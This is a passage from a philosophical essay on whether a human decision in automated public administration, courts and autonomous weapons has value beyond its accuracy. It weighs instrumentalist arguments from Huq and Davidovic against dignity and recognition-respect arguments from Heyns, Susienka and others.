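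An argument from the test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If human decisions were valuable only for their results, the software office would lack nothing of value.
2. The software office does lack something of value.
3. So human decisions are not valuable only for their results.

The first premise is true only if "results" covers everything a human decision brings about. If claimants lose sleep after a refusal by software, or if caseworkers lose skills they would need in a crisis, the two offices do not have equal results. People disagree about the second premise. Even if it is true, the conclusion does not settle whether a human decision matters for its own sake, as part of fair treatment or as a symbol.

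An earlier version of this test comes from G. E. Moore, who advised philosophers to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would be good. A human decision is hard to imagine in isolation, because it has to be about someone. But Moore also held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that awareness of a beautiful object has great value, although neither the awareness nor the object has much value by itself. Comparing two complete offices allows for this, since a human decision might add value to an office even if it has none by itself.

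Changing one detail at a time helps to identify what, if anything, the software office lacks. Suppose that the caseworker signs whatever the software recommends, without opening a file. The only difference between the offices is then that one has a human formally in charge. Anyone who thinks this office is no better than the other must believe that the value lies in a person considering the case, which a law requiring only a signature does not secure. Anyone who still prefers the office with the signature probably values the signature as a symbol.

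Now suppose the caseworker reads every file closely but feels nothing for the claimants and treats them as puzzles to solve. If the farm worker is no better off with her than with software, he wants concern, which conscientious officials sometimes lack and no statute can make them feel. If he is better off with her, it may be enough that someone who understands what poverty is has thought about his case.

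A lottery is harder to include, since drawing lots for ordinary claims would match the caseworker's decisions only by coincidence. It can be included for the emergency grant, where either award is acceptable. Some people would accept a draw between the two applicants but object if software ranked them. They must be objecting to a machine judging people, because a draw involves no judgement of anyone. Others would find the draw just as bad because no person weighed an eviction against the care of a disabled child. They object to the absence of human judgement, and it makes little difference to them whether a machine replaces it.

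Finally, suppose that the farm worker never learns who decided, because his letter does not say and he never asks. He then cannot feel hurt at being refused by a machine. If he loses nothing else when a machine decides, the human decision mattered only for its effect on his feelings. Otherwise, he can lose something of value without knowing it, as a man can lose his wife's fidelity without finding out. This variant assumes that the agency does not lie to him, because a lie would be a separate wrong and would confuse the comparison.

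Intuitions about all these cases may rest on doubts about the software's accuracy. People can agree to assume that two offices make the same mistakes and still feel that the caseworker would have caught something. They may be right, because two offices that decided the same thousand claims identically might have decided the next one differently if the claimant's circumstances were ones the software's designers had not anticipated. Preferring the caseworker for that reason is sensible, but it values her instrumentally, as a safeguard against mistakes.

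The thought experiment therefore has to make the offices equal on every claim that might have come in, not only those that did. This removes the reason for doubt but makes the software unlike any that people have met, so there is little reason to trust their reactions to it. People can also be biased in favor of the software. A claimant who has dealt with a prejudiced official may imagine that software is impartial even when told that it makes exactly the same errors.

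One could check for such doubts by supposing that the software wrongly refuses ten people instead of forty. Someone who then switches to the software office may have been worried about accuracy all along. But they may equally think that a human decision has some value of its own and that sparing thirty people a wrongful refusal is worth more. Asking whether anything of value was lost in reducing the mistakes to ten is therefore more informative than asking which office is better overall.

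### Whose control, and over whom

The equal-results test focuses on the decision subject, but control might also be good for whoever has it. Nyholm argues that its value depends on who controls whom or what. He thinks self-control may be good in itself, because many philosophers regard it as part of things that are good in themselves, such as virtue, personal autonomy and human dignity. Control over another adult is bad in itself, most obviously in slavery. Control over a machine could therefore be good in itself if it amounted to a kind of self-control.

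Nyholm thinks that human control of AI sometimes has value in itself. When people use AI to pursue their own goals, its activity can be an extension of their own, and controlling it is then a form of self-control. He compares a person who loses control of such a system to someone who drinks too much, gets into a car and then loses control of it. Likewise, a hospital or police force that keeps control of its software shows organisational self-control, which might be admirable apart from any harm it prevents.

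The benefits agency fits this account better than its caseworker does. The agency uses the software to pursue its own aims and make decisions in its name, so if it could not explain or stop its refusals, it would be a little like the drunk driver. But when the caseworker disregards a score, she is not restraining herself, because neither the aims nor the software is hers. She contributes to the agency's self-control, as do managers who monitor the software and could withdraw it. Organisational self-control is therefore no reason to assign a caseworker to every file.

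It is also doubtful that an agency's self-control is always good. Nyholm notes that Kant counted self-control as part of a person's inner worth but thought it unconditionally good only when combined with a good will. An agency that used its software with great discipline to refuse eligible people would have plenty of self-control, but that self-control would harm claimants.

The agency's control of its software is also power over the people the software scores. If the caseworker is free to depart from the score, she can help the farm worker, but his income then depends more on her goodwill. What people in the agency see as self-control may look to him like control by another person, which on Nyholm's account is bad in itself. The comparison with slavery goes too far, since an official who applies published rules and answers to a tribunal does not run a claimant's life. Removing the caseworker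 would not free him from the agency either, because it could exercise the same power through software.

Nyholm's account supports the farm worker more directly when he has the control himself. Nyholm cites Martha Nussbaum, who lists control over one's environment among the capabilities that make up a dignified life and treats it as good in itself. She has in mind political participation and rights to work and own property. The farm worker would have a modest version of such control if he could submit payslips, contest a score and appeal, whether a person or a program made the original decision.

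### What people will pay to decide

Economists have measured how much people value deciding for themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired participants as a "principal" and an "agent". One member of each pair chose between two projects, one better paid for the principal and the other for the agent, and decided how much effort to put in. More effort made success more likely but cost the decision-maker money. Principals could keep the decision or delegate it, and they stated the lowest effort by the agent at which they would delegate. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should have seemed equally attractive to them.

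Each of these options amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. The researchers later offered principals the same gambles with no decision attached and measured the certain sum each principal considered as good as each gamble. Principals tended to value the delegation gamble more highly, whereas they would have valued the two equally if they had cared only about the money. They had therefore required a better gamble as compensation for letting someone else decide.

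Few of these results apply to the farm worker. The principals were paying to make a decision themselves, but he makes no decision in either office. The caseworker is perhaps the closest match in the agency, since she may resent handing over her decisions to software. The principals' alternative was to let another person decide, and many of them disliked that. This gives little reason to think that people value having a stranger decide about them. The experiment also did not compare human decision-makers with machines.

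Economists call the value of something "intrinsic" when people will pay more for it than it earns them. Philosophers usually mean that the thing is worth valuing, which willingness to pay cannot establish. A gambler might pay extra to throw the dice herself, even though this doesn't improve her odds, but few would conclude that casinos are obliged to let her. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, contrasts theories on which something is good because people desire it with Moore's theory, on which goodness is an objective property. If desire makes things good, the experiment is evidence that deciding is good for people who want to decide. Showing the same about having a caseworker decide would require a different study, of what claimants want.

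Even such a study would have limits. Claimants might prefer a caseworker because they distrust the software or are used to dealing with people. An agency should probably still take their preference into account, since ignoring it could cause distress and drive eligible people away, but that reason is instrumental. A claimant who does not care who decides might still lose something he has good reason to want, and anyone who thinks human decisions have intrinsic value has to say what that reason is.

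## The case that human control is only a means

Some writers doubt that anyone can give such a reason. They think people want a caseworker to decide because they expect something from her, such as fewer mistakes or somebody to blame. If software or a better appeals system provided the same thing, nothing of value would be missing. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People demand human control of automated decisions for some purpose.
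2. It is possible to name each of these purposes.
3. For each purpose, evidence or good design settles whether the process needs a human, and where.
4. So human control has no general claim of its own.

People who accept this argument, who might be called instrumentalists, need not oppose human control. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. If a claimant did not answer an automated questionnaire, MIDAS began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. An instrumentalist would have wanted reviewers in Michigan, but would also have asked why the reviewers were still wrong so often.

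### Five purposes

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic complains that people argue about who should have control, and when, without asking what that control is for. She identifies five purposes and argues that each calls for a different arrangement.

If the purpose of human control is safety and precision, evidence alone should decide where in the process to place a person. That may be at the end, in a supervisory role, or only at the point where someone chooses whether to use the system. When a ship is defending itself against a swarm of drones, there may be no time for a human decision. For these purposes, users may need to know only when not to trust the system. The agency could tell its caseworker that the software misreads irregular earnings without explaining how it calculates a score.

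The agency has more freedom in assigning responsibility. It could make the caseworker, her manager or its director responsible for refusals, and even an arbitrary choice would do if it were clear. Whoever it chose would need to know enough to be justified in believing the software's output, since otherwise their ignorance might excuse them. Davidovic separates responsibility from accountability, which sometimes requires only knowing why the decision went one way rather than another. A program that explains the software's output could provide that knowledge, but responsibility would still require a person, because nobody can meaningfully hold a machine responsible.

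Her third purpose is morality and dignity. Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity, and most versions of this view require a human to be the last link in the chain that leads to a death. Davidovic thinks similar reasons might apply to end-of-life care or the distribution of social services, even where safety and precision are not at stake.

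The fourth, democratic engagement and consent, gives some of the control to the people whom the system judges. Even if a parole board's tool is precise and makes equally few false predictions of reoffending for each racial group, prisoners might still need to understand its assessments well enough to challenge them. In the benefits agency case, the farm worker would exercise this kind of control.

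The last purpose of human control is institutional stability, for which the appearance of control may be enough. A backup driver who makes a self-driving car no safer might still lead pedestrians to trust it. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason to require human control. In a benefits agency it would be a poor one, because a caseworker who signed every refusal without reading it would serve this purpose as long as claimants didn't know.

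Davidovic wants people to state the purpose of human control before they design it. She does not conclude that control is only a means, and two of the purposes she discusses make that hard to conclude. An agency has to run tests to find out whether safety requires a caseworker, but it could not find out by testing whether dignity does, because on the views she describes, having a human involved is part of what dignity demands. She also writes that democratic engagement often has little to do with reducing harm and is instead necessary for procedural justice, which would give it constitutive value. The instrumentalist's conclusion therefore follows only if every purpose is a result that something other than human control could in principle produce.

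One response to the argument from dignity is to reduce dignity to other purposes. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument and find the weaker one "perhaps more palatable". The strong version holds that a person's involvement makes a decision more humane simply because the person is human. The weaker version holds that the person helps by doing something useful, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting people contest the result. If the weaker version is right, better software and better appeals could provide everything that dignity adds to the list of purposes. But instrumentalists have to defeat the strong version, and describing a weaker alternative does not do that.

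Democratic engagement is easier for them to handle, because prisoners could understand and challenge an assessment that no person had made.

### Huq's objections to a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) examines the possible grounds for such a right and rejects them all. He focuses mainly on American public bodies that use software to make predictions, for instance about bail or welfare.

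Huq points out that people choose the data on which software learns, decide what it should predict and test the results. Every automated decision therefore already involves people, and a right to human involvement of any kind would require nothing new. The right must instead mean that a person judges the case after the software has classified someone. Huq then asks why human involvement should matter so much at that stage.

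Accuracy is the most obvious reason to want human control, but it favours software if software has the lower risk of error. Huq cites evidence that machine-learning tools generally make fewer mistakes overall than people when both can do the same task. American courts do not promise anyone a correct verdict, only a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low. Huq is more troubled by mistakes that fall mainly on one racial group, but he argues that human decisions can have the same pattern and more mistakes.

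Others value taking part in a decision even when it cannot change the result. Huq finds little support for this interest in American criminal law. Defendants' right to choose a lawyer protects their choice of representative, not their personal participation. Those who represent themselves must follow formal rules they may barely understand. He also doubts that facing an official is more dignified than facing a program. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and software could spare her that. If another program can explain the result, the wish for a human to talk to might be "little more than an aesthetic preference" that our children may not share. Some people hope a person will show them mercy, but Huq does not think mercy can be the basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it.

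The point about humiliation is a good reason not to assume that human decisions are dignified, but it does not show that a considerate caseworker adds nothing. Current law is also weak evidence here, and Huq treats it as only a rough guide to moral value. He is not convinced by the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who ties the law's moral claim on citizens' allegiance to their participation as equals, but he says in a footnote that he is not sure he has a complete answer to him.

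Participation may also be useful, because claimants have information that the software lacks. Huq gives an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq replies that reviewers who can correct mistakes can also introduce them, and that the law should consider the overall mix of corrections and new mistakes. His main example is a very simple algorithm, the federal sentencing guidelines, which the US Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found wider racial disparities too. He also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions worse by overriding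 them.

A narrower right would give human review only to people the software had turned down. Huq expects it to attract both the Catherine Taylors and the "Elizabeth Taylors", his name for people the software rightly refused. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than merit is, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell the two groups apart. Mistakes in the appellant's favour can also harm other people. Money paid to an ineligible claimant could have gone to someone in need, and a defendant wrongly released on bail may commit a violent crime.

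Huq adds that a review is often pointless when the law already specifies which facts count. That is a fair answer to someone who wants an exception to the rules, but not to Taylor, who wanted the agency to apply its rules to the right facts.

His last reply is that if the data leave out something important, the agency should improve the data. That would serve seasonal workers better than an appeal that helps only one of them. But the agency must first learn of the problem, and it may do so from the farm worker's appeal. Huq concedes that individual reviews, alongside audits, may help to diagnose faults in a system.

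A human decision might also protect people other than the decision subject. Requiring human decisions slows the state down, which could be good if the alternative is a rapid spread of armed drones. It may also check the power of governments and companies that hold large amounts of data, or keep the law open to revision. Huq sympathises with these aims but thinks an individual right to a human decision serves them badly, because it depends on scattered and often vulnerable people choosing to use it. He argues that half a century of procedural rights for criminal defendants has shown how readily the state finds other ways to exert its power.

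Huq also rejects the ideas that only human decisions can be properly reasoned or properly individual. But he tests each ground separately, so he does not rule out that several grounds too weak to justify a right by themselves could justify one together. He allows that the wider social concerns could give the right "collateral support".

### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq's tentative alternative is a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. It should also be compatible with due process, privacy and equality, though he says working out how will take more research. Agencies should not use software where they lack adequate data, where nothing measurable corresponds to what they want to know, or where the decision requires moral judgement.

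In a companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* (2020), Huq argues that individual lawsuits are a poor way to enforce rights against such systems, because the harm comes from choices about their design. He prefers regulation in advance and lawsuits on behalf of many people afterwards.

Statisticians use "calibrated" in a narrower sense. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30 of every 100 claims it rates as 30% likely to be ineligible are ineligible. This is a property of groups, and a calibrated score can be useless. If one claim in five is ineligible, software that gives every claim a score of 20% is calibrated but does not help distinguish eligible claims from ineligible ones. Huq's standard is more demanding, but it also judges the system as a whole. An industry's common standards may also be low.

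Neither kind of calibration would have helped Taylor much. Huq says the most pertinent question is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. He compares this to criminal trials, where the standard of reasonable doubt implies that society tolerates some wrongful convictions. But a society can accept that risk and still owe wrongly convicted prisoners their release once they are proved innocent. Likewise, a person misjudged by software still has a legitimate complaint, even if the software is usually right.

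This complaint supports a right to have mistakes corrected, but perhaps not a right to have a human correct them. A second program could compare the farm worker's payslips with the harvest dates and reverse the refusal. If he still had a complaint after that, it would have to be about something other than accuracy, whether in his own case or in general.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) considers the motives behind the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". In the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop may be a good start but often does not protect people from bias or error. Since Britain no longer has a general right to a human decision, he thinks it needs other forms of protection.

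This objection differs from Huq's, which is that the usual grounds do not justify a right. A right can fail on all counts even if its purposes are sound. A law meant to protect dignity might fail because employers satisfy it with nominal reviews, but dignity would still matter just as much. Adams-Prassl still proposes to foster human agency by involving people at other points, before, after and above the loop.

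### The price in wrong decisions

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that lawmakers insist on human control most strongly where mistakes would do the most harm, despite what she sees as significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care, transport and public administration.

Suppose the benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a year. Its caseworkers get 12% wrong, or 1,200, and its software would get 8% wrong, or 800. Keeping the caseworkers would then lead to 400 more wrong decisions a year.

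To find out its real error rates, the agency could reserve a random set of claims for people to decide, as Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*. It would also need an independent check on both sets of decisions, because when a caseworker and the software disagree, either could be wrong.

The 400 is a net figure. Perhaps 500 claims are so confusing that both the caseworkers and the software get them wrong. Switching to software would then prevent 700 other mistakes that the caseworkers make and introduce 300 that they would have avoided. The farm worker could easily be among the 300, along with most other claimants who have irregular earnings, while the improvement would go to people with simpler lives.

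The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. The caseworkers might wrongly refuse 300 eligible people and pay 900 ineligible ones, while the software might refuse 600 eligible people and pay 200 ineligible ones. The software would still make 400 fewer mistakes, but it would deny twice as many eligible people money they were owed. An instrumentalist could reasonably prefer the caseworkers in that case, even while caring only about results.

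Suppose that all 400 extra mistakes are refusals of eligible people. All 10,000 claimants would get the value of a human decision, so there would be 25 human decisions for every extra mistake. If it made sense to add up such benefits and harms, keeping the caseworkers would be justified as long as the value of one human decision was more than a twenty-fifth of the harm of a wrongful refusal.

That might be true of a parking permit application, but it is much harder to believe when a refusal means losing the rent money. Many people would also reject the calculation itself, because having a person decide 25 strangers' claims does not compensate someone facing eviction. To justify 400 such refusals, a human decision would have to be worth a great deal to each claimant, and its defenders would have to explain why.

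The extra mistakes are easier to justify if claimants choose to risk them. The agency could let software decide by default and assign a caseworker to anyone who asked for one, after telling them that their risk of a mistake would rise from 8% to 12%. A claimant who accepted that risk could hardly complain that someone else had sacrificed her interests to an ideal. This would not work where mistakes mostly hurt other people, as in decisions about bail. It would also serve claimants badly if they misunderstood the risk, so the agency would have to explain it well.

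Human decisions may have value in themselves even if the mistakes people make outweigh it. Crootof and colleagues note that protecting dignity sometimes has to be balanced against preventing other serious harms. Similarly, a person who breaks a promise to a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but the promise still mattered, and she owes her friend an explanation.

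Instrumentalists and people who value human decisions for their own sake are most likely to disagree in practice when the gap in accuracy between humans and software is small. If the caseworkers improved until they matched the software's 8% error rate and made the same kinds of mistakes, an instrumentalist would choose whichever was cheaper, unless the caseworkers served another purpose. Someone who values human decisions for their own sake would pay something to keep the caseworkers. The two might still disagree if the caseworkers' error rate were 8.1%, which would mean ten more mistakes a year than the software makes.

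### Purposes missing from the list

The premise that we can name every purpose of human control depends on how complete the list is. Crootof and colleagues give nine roles for a human in the loop, some of which Davidovic does not name. A human may be there to slow decisions down, to preserve a job or to help people use the system. They call their list "illustrative rather than exhaustive". They also point out that a regulator may want a human in the loop for reasons unrelated to performance, even if performance suffers.

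Shany finds the right to a human decision harder to connect to existing human rights, such as privacy or due process, than other digital rights. An instrumentalist could take this as a sign that the right protects nothing in particular, but it may equally mean that the right protects something the older rights leave out. If human control were only a means of securing privacy and due process, one would expect the connection to be easy to make.

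The philosopher Linda Eggert discussed the right to a human decision in an Oxford lecture. The OxTalks abstract gives three possible grounds for it: human dignity, the desire to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values that might partly consist in having humans decide. None of these is simply a matter of getting more decisions right. Eggert thinks the right is difficult but not impossible to justify, and that broader principles of justice may often achieve its aims better.

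Instrumentalists cannot prove that their list of values is complete, but nobody can prove this of any such list. They can fairly ask their opponents to name what is missing, since an agency cannot weigh an unnamed value against 400 wrongful refusals.

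## Dignity and the recognition owed to the person judged

People who believe that even a flawless machine decision would lack something often say the missing element is respect for human dignity. Lawyers and philosophers developed this view mainly in the debate over autonomous weapons, where the decision is whom to kill.

### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer at the University of Pretoria, investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations. His 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* objected to giving robots the power of life and death over people.

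In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns calls killing by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm" and asks both "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" In his view, machines can do it if they pick lawful targets at least as well as soldiers. He suggests that experts test this by comparing the results of human and machine attacks. He accepts that machines might one day pass this test and save many lives, but he still thinks they should not do it, just as human rights law forbids torture even where it might save lives.

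One of his reasons is that a weapon choosing its own targets treats people as objects to destroy, reduced to the zeros and ones of its code. Its victims also lose any hope of mercy. Killing an enemy is often lawful, but a human attacker must also judge that it is warranted in the particular case. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a badly damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

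That hope might survive some kinds of automation. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, points out that a weapon programmed to accept surrender could do so more predictably than soldiers, who sometimes torture or kill their prisoners. If mercy matters because it saves lives, engineers can build some of it into weapons. To keep his objection, Heyns has to say that people deserve an attacker who understands what killing them means, whether or not that understanding saves them.

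In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two explanations of what the machine lacks. One is moral judgement, which they thought required something like moral imagination or the ability to see certain facts as moral considerations. They argued that no set of rules can capture this judgement, so programmers cannot give it to a machine. That argument is weaker now, because modern systems learn from examples instead of following a list of rules. Still, a system that learns to reach the same conclusions as good judges may not be exercising moral judgement.

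Their other explanation, as *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises it, is that using such weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because they cannot act for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a soldier who obeys every rule in a just war but enlisted because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Sending him seems wrong, even if he acts just as a better soldier would. They compare the machine to a sociopath who fights just as correctly but does not care about the deaths. They think this objection is strong, but that much better results could outweigh it.

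In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that the objection "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, so it might be better than an army of hateful soldiers.

Some of this applies to courts and benefits agencies. Heyns says that justice would remain "a strictly human affair" even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a judge's. He also compares autonomous weapons to laws that impose the death penalty on everyone who meets certain criteria, without a judge considering whether the particular person should die. But people wrote and applied those laws, so the objection to them must be that they settle people's fates in advance by a general rule, not that a machine decided. Benefits law also consists largely of general rules.

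Other parts of the weapons debate do not carry over to the farm worker's case. Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life, so a commander who sends a machine to attack them violates that condition. The farm worker never made such an agreement with the agency.

In some ways, though, a civil decision calls for more respect than an act of war. Officials usually have time to think. The state also has a different relationship with people under its protection than with its enemies, as Heyns said of police work by machines in UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*.

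### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka makes the case for civil decisions in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She relies on Stephen Darwall's 1977 article *Two Kinds of Respect*, which separates esteem for people's merits from *recognition respect*, the respect owed to someone simply as a person. The caseworker may think the farm worker disorganised and have little esteem for him, but she still owes him recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that he is a person when she decides what to do.

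The philosopher Uriah Kriegel illustrates this attitude with an example that Haiden discusses. A customer who is tempted to treat a waiter as a background character in the customer's own story should realise on reflection that the waiter has a story of his own.

Susienka's main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some high-stakes decisions arise within relationships, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient, that give one party duties to the other.
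2. Whoever makes such a decision owes the other person recognition respect.
3. A decision shows this respect only if a moral agent bears its moral weight.
4. AI cannot bear moral weight.
5. So when AI makes such a decision, it deprives the other person of respect they have a claim to, even if the decision is correct.

To bear the moral weight of a sentence, a judge must endorse it as right for this defendant, knowing what it will do to the defendant's life, and take responsibility for it. Reading out a computer's sentence is not enough. Susienka also expects the judge to feel something, since a decision that changes someone's life "ought not leave us cold". The argument is stronger without that requirement, because a judge with thirty years' experience may feel little and still consider each defendant with great care.

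Susienka argues that AI cannot bear moral weight because it has no body like ours, no self-consciousness and no emotions, and does not share the vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. Her objection applies even when a machine makes no mistakes, so it differs from the familiar worry that nobody will answer for them. In the equal-results test, nobody in the software office would have taken each decision seriously. If she is right, a human decision has constitutive value, because it is part of treating a person with respect.

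She also argues that handing over such decisions degrades the people who hand them over. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that democracy breaks down when citizens lose a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, and that people develop fully only by helping to shape its values. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her has an occasion to ask whether the law is just, but nobody has to ask this if software imposes the sentence. Susienka expects most of the damage to come gradually, as people lose the habit of judging and their faith in one another's judgement. Heyns similarly fears that people may have less incentive to prevent war if they leave the killing to machines.

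Much of this is a prediction and may be false. Haiden answers the same argument about weapons by saying that generals far from the battlefield, and politicians even farther away, can still be moral agents. Citizens could likewise take responsibility for how courts and agencies use software, and caseworkers relieved of routine files might have more time for hard ones.

Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't give the farm worker a claim of his own to a human decision. If the only reason to have a caseworker decide his case were to keep her conscience in practice, he could fairly complain that the agency was using his misfortune to train her.

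### Officials who recognise no one

Many human decisions also fail to meet the third premise. A caseworker with eight seconds for each file does not know what a refusal will do to the farm worker and hardly regards the refusal as her own decision. In a large agency, one official may check his income, another his address and a third sign the letter, without any of them considering what the refusal means for him. He gets no recognition from these officials, so replacing them with software would not take any away.

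Susienka can accept this. She warns against turning moments of great moral importance into "merely bureaucratic affairs", and says that people go unrecognised when a community spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody acknowledges having any. An agency still owes people respect when it fails to give it. But her argument then counts against the human office as well as the software, and gives no reason to keep hurried caseworkers.

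A defender of the hurried office might cite Heyns, who admits that some people do not understand the importance of life but says that machines by their nature never can. One caseworker in a hundred may stop at the farm worker's file and wonder about him, as Stigler did with the bomber. That chance has some value, but the agency could offer the same chance by automating its decisions and giving one refusal in a hundred, picked at random, a careful hearing.

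Some officials despise the people they judge, which is worse than ignoring them. A judge may understand what prison will mean to a defendant and take full responsibility for sending him there, yet despise his ethnic group. Many defendants would rather face software that has no opinion of them than such a judge. MacIntosh (2017) goes further, arguing that because designers can make machines without human biases, societies should automate the making, administration and enforcement of law as much as possible.

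On Susienka's account, recognition means taking someone seriously as a moral equal, which a contemptuous judge does not do. A machine also gives the defendant no respect, but it does not insult him as this judge does. A respectful judge is therefore better than a machine, and a machine may be better than a contemptuous judge. The choice between human judges and machines depends partly on how common contempt is and whether courts can identify and remove contemptuous judges, so even people who value recognition for its own sake need evidence about how judges behave.

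MacIntosh's remedy is also less reliable than it sounds. Susienka notes that the sentencing tool COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black people than for white people. A court that knows of such a pattern and still relies on the scores shows little respect for the people it harms, even though the software itself has no contempt for them.

Susienka acknowledges that people who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and she would not stop them from having one. This means a person can waive recognition, unlike the right to a human decision in Italy's employment rules. She is more troubled by a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She thinks people should ask how far divisions and mistrust among them explain the result.

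### Recognition at a distance

Perhaps somebody other than the decision-maker can provide the recognition. The agency's designers could interview seasonal workers and test the software on their claims, and a sympathetic official could then explain each refusal face to face. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers the similar idea that weapons' behaviour might directly express their human commanders' reasons for deploying them. Haiden suggests that states could show their commitment to life by counting and evaluating every death their weapons cause and making those who launch them justify the decision.

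Darwall's definition gives this objection some force. Everyone is owed recognition respect equally, simply as a person, so it is unclear why showing it should require anyone to study a particular life. A law that gives every claimant the same hearing and appeal arguably treats them all as persons already. Susienka replies that treating everyone alike is not enough, because a defendant needs the judge to recognise him as an equal in a vulnerable position.

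This reply depends on the further premise that when someone has great power over a vulnerable person, respect includes considering what the decision will mean for that person in particular. The premise is plausible for doctors. A hospital that sent a correct terminal diagnosis by automated message would wrong the patient, even if the designers had worded the message tenderly. But it is hard to say whether the wrong lies in who made the diagnosis or only in how the patient learned of it.

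Susienka thinks a doctor who merely tells a patient the machine's diagnosis does not show recognition. But a doctor who studies the scan, agrees with the machine and makes the diagnosis her own before telling the patient seems to do everything that bearing the moral weight requires, even though the machine reached the conclusion first. The software's designers cannot do the same, because they never knew that this patient existed. Recognition therefore seems to require a person at the end of the process, but to allow extensive use of software before that.

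Haiden doubts that machine decisions are necessarily disrespectful. He imagines a newspaper that sends a conscientious critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. The pianist might feel slighted, or might be glad of a widely read critic who could help his career. What an act signals depends on how people interpret it. An agency that automates refusals could be telling claimants that they are not worth an official's time, or that their income should not depend on an official's mood.

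Susienka can object that nobody took responsibility for a judgement about this person, which is true or false regardless of what people think software expresses. Shany relies more on appearances, arguing in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that the power to decide someone's fate implies a higher rank. Automated decisions might therefore suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above human beings. But few people think that a traffic light outranks the drivers it stops, and the agency has power over the farm worker whichever tool it uses.

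### A moral agent, human or not

None of these arguments shows that the decision-maker must be human. Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked to agents who can reason about moral considerations, not to "humans per se". Haiden thinks the real objection is to letting something without consciousness decide the fate of beings who have it. If an alien with a mind like ours understood what prison was and took responsibility for the sentences she imposed, she could presumably give a defendant recognition. This counts against the view that a person makes a decision more humane simply by being human.

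Susienka says that even if AI became a moral agent, it would still lack the obligations that human beings have to one another through their relationships, so people might be wrong to hand their duties over to it. But a judge's duties to a defendant come from the office of judge, which a state could in principle give to any moral agent.

Shared vulnerability is a better reason to prefer a human. A human judge has been ill and afraid, and she can imagine losing twenty years of her life. A machine that its owners could copy or restart might understand such a loss very differently. For now, requiring a human is also a sensible way to ensure that the judge is a moral agent, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine is one.

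### Prediction and freedom

In *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, Schultz (2026) doubts that algorithms can treat people justly. His argument, which does not depend on special relationships, starts from Rawls's view that fair cooperation requires people to see one another as free and equal. Treating people as free means treating them as able to form and pursue their own idea of a good life, and as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", roughly, people entitled to make claims on society in their own right.

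Schultz argues that algorithms cannot give the person judged the recognition they are owed, because algorithms do not think and because they work by treating human behaviour as predictable. In his example, a court denies bail after COMPAS estimates a 75% chance that the defendant will flee. That figure does not reflect the defendant's ability to decide to stay.

But human officials predict too. A judge who refuses bail because she expects the defendant to flee is relying on a prediction, whether it comes from software or from her experience. If prediction is incompatible with treating people as free, then it is wrong to base bail on prediction even when a human judge decides. Prediction is also not always disrespectful. Someone may be sure that a friend will keep a promise because she knows what he has chosen to care about.

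The best answer to this is that a judge can do more than predict. She can ask the defendant what he intends, hear him promise to return, and treat that promise as a reason to release him, whereas in a risk score the promise is at most one more piece of data. The objection then applies only to decisions based on prediction alone. Schultz partly accepts this limit, because he thinks a court may preserve fairness if it has independent reasons for its decision that treat the defendant as free.

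It is also doubtful that every instrument a court uses must regard people as free. As Schultz himself notes, Rawls's theory is about society's basic institutions and the people who cooperate through them. The people who apply a statute book can regard others as free even though the book cannot.

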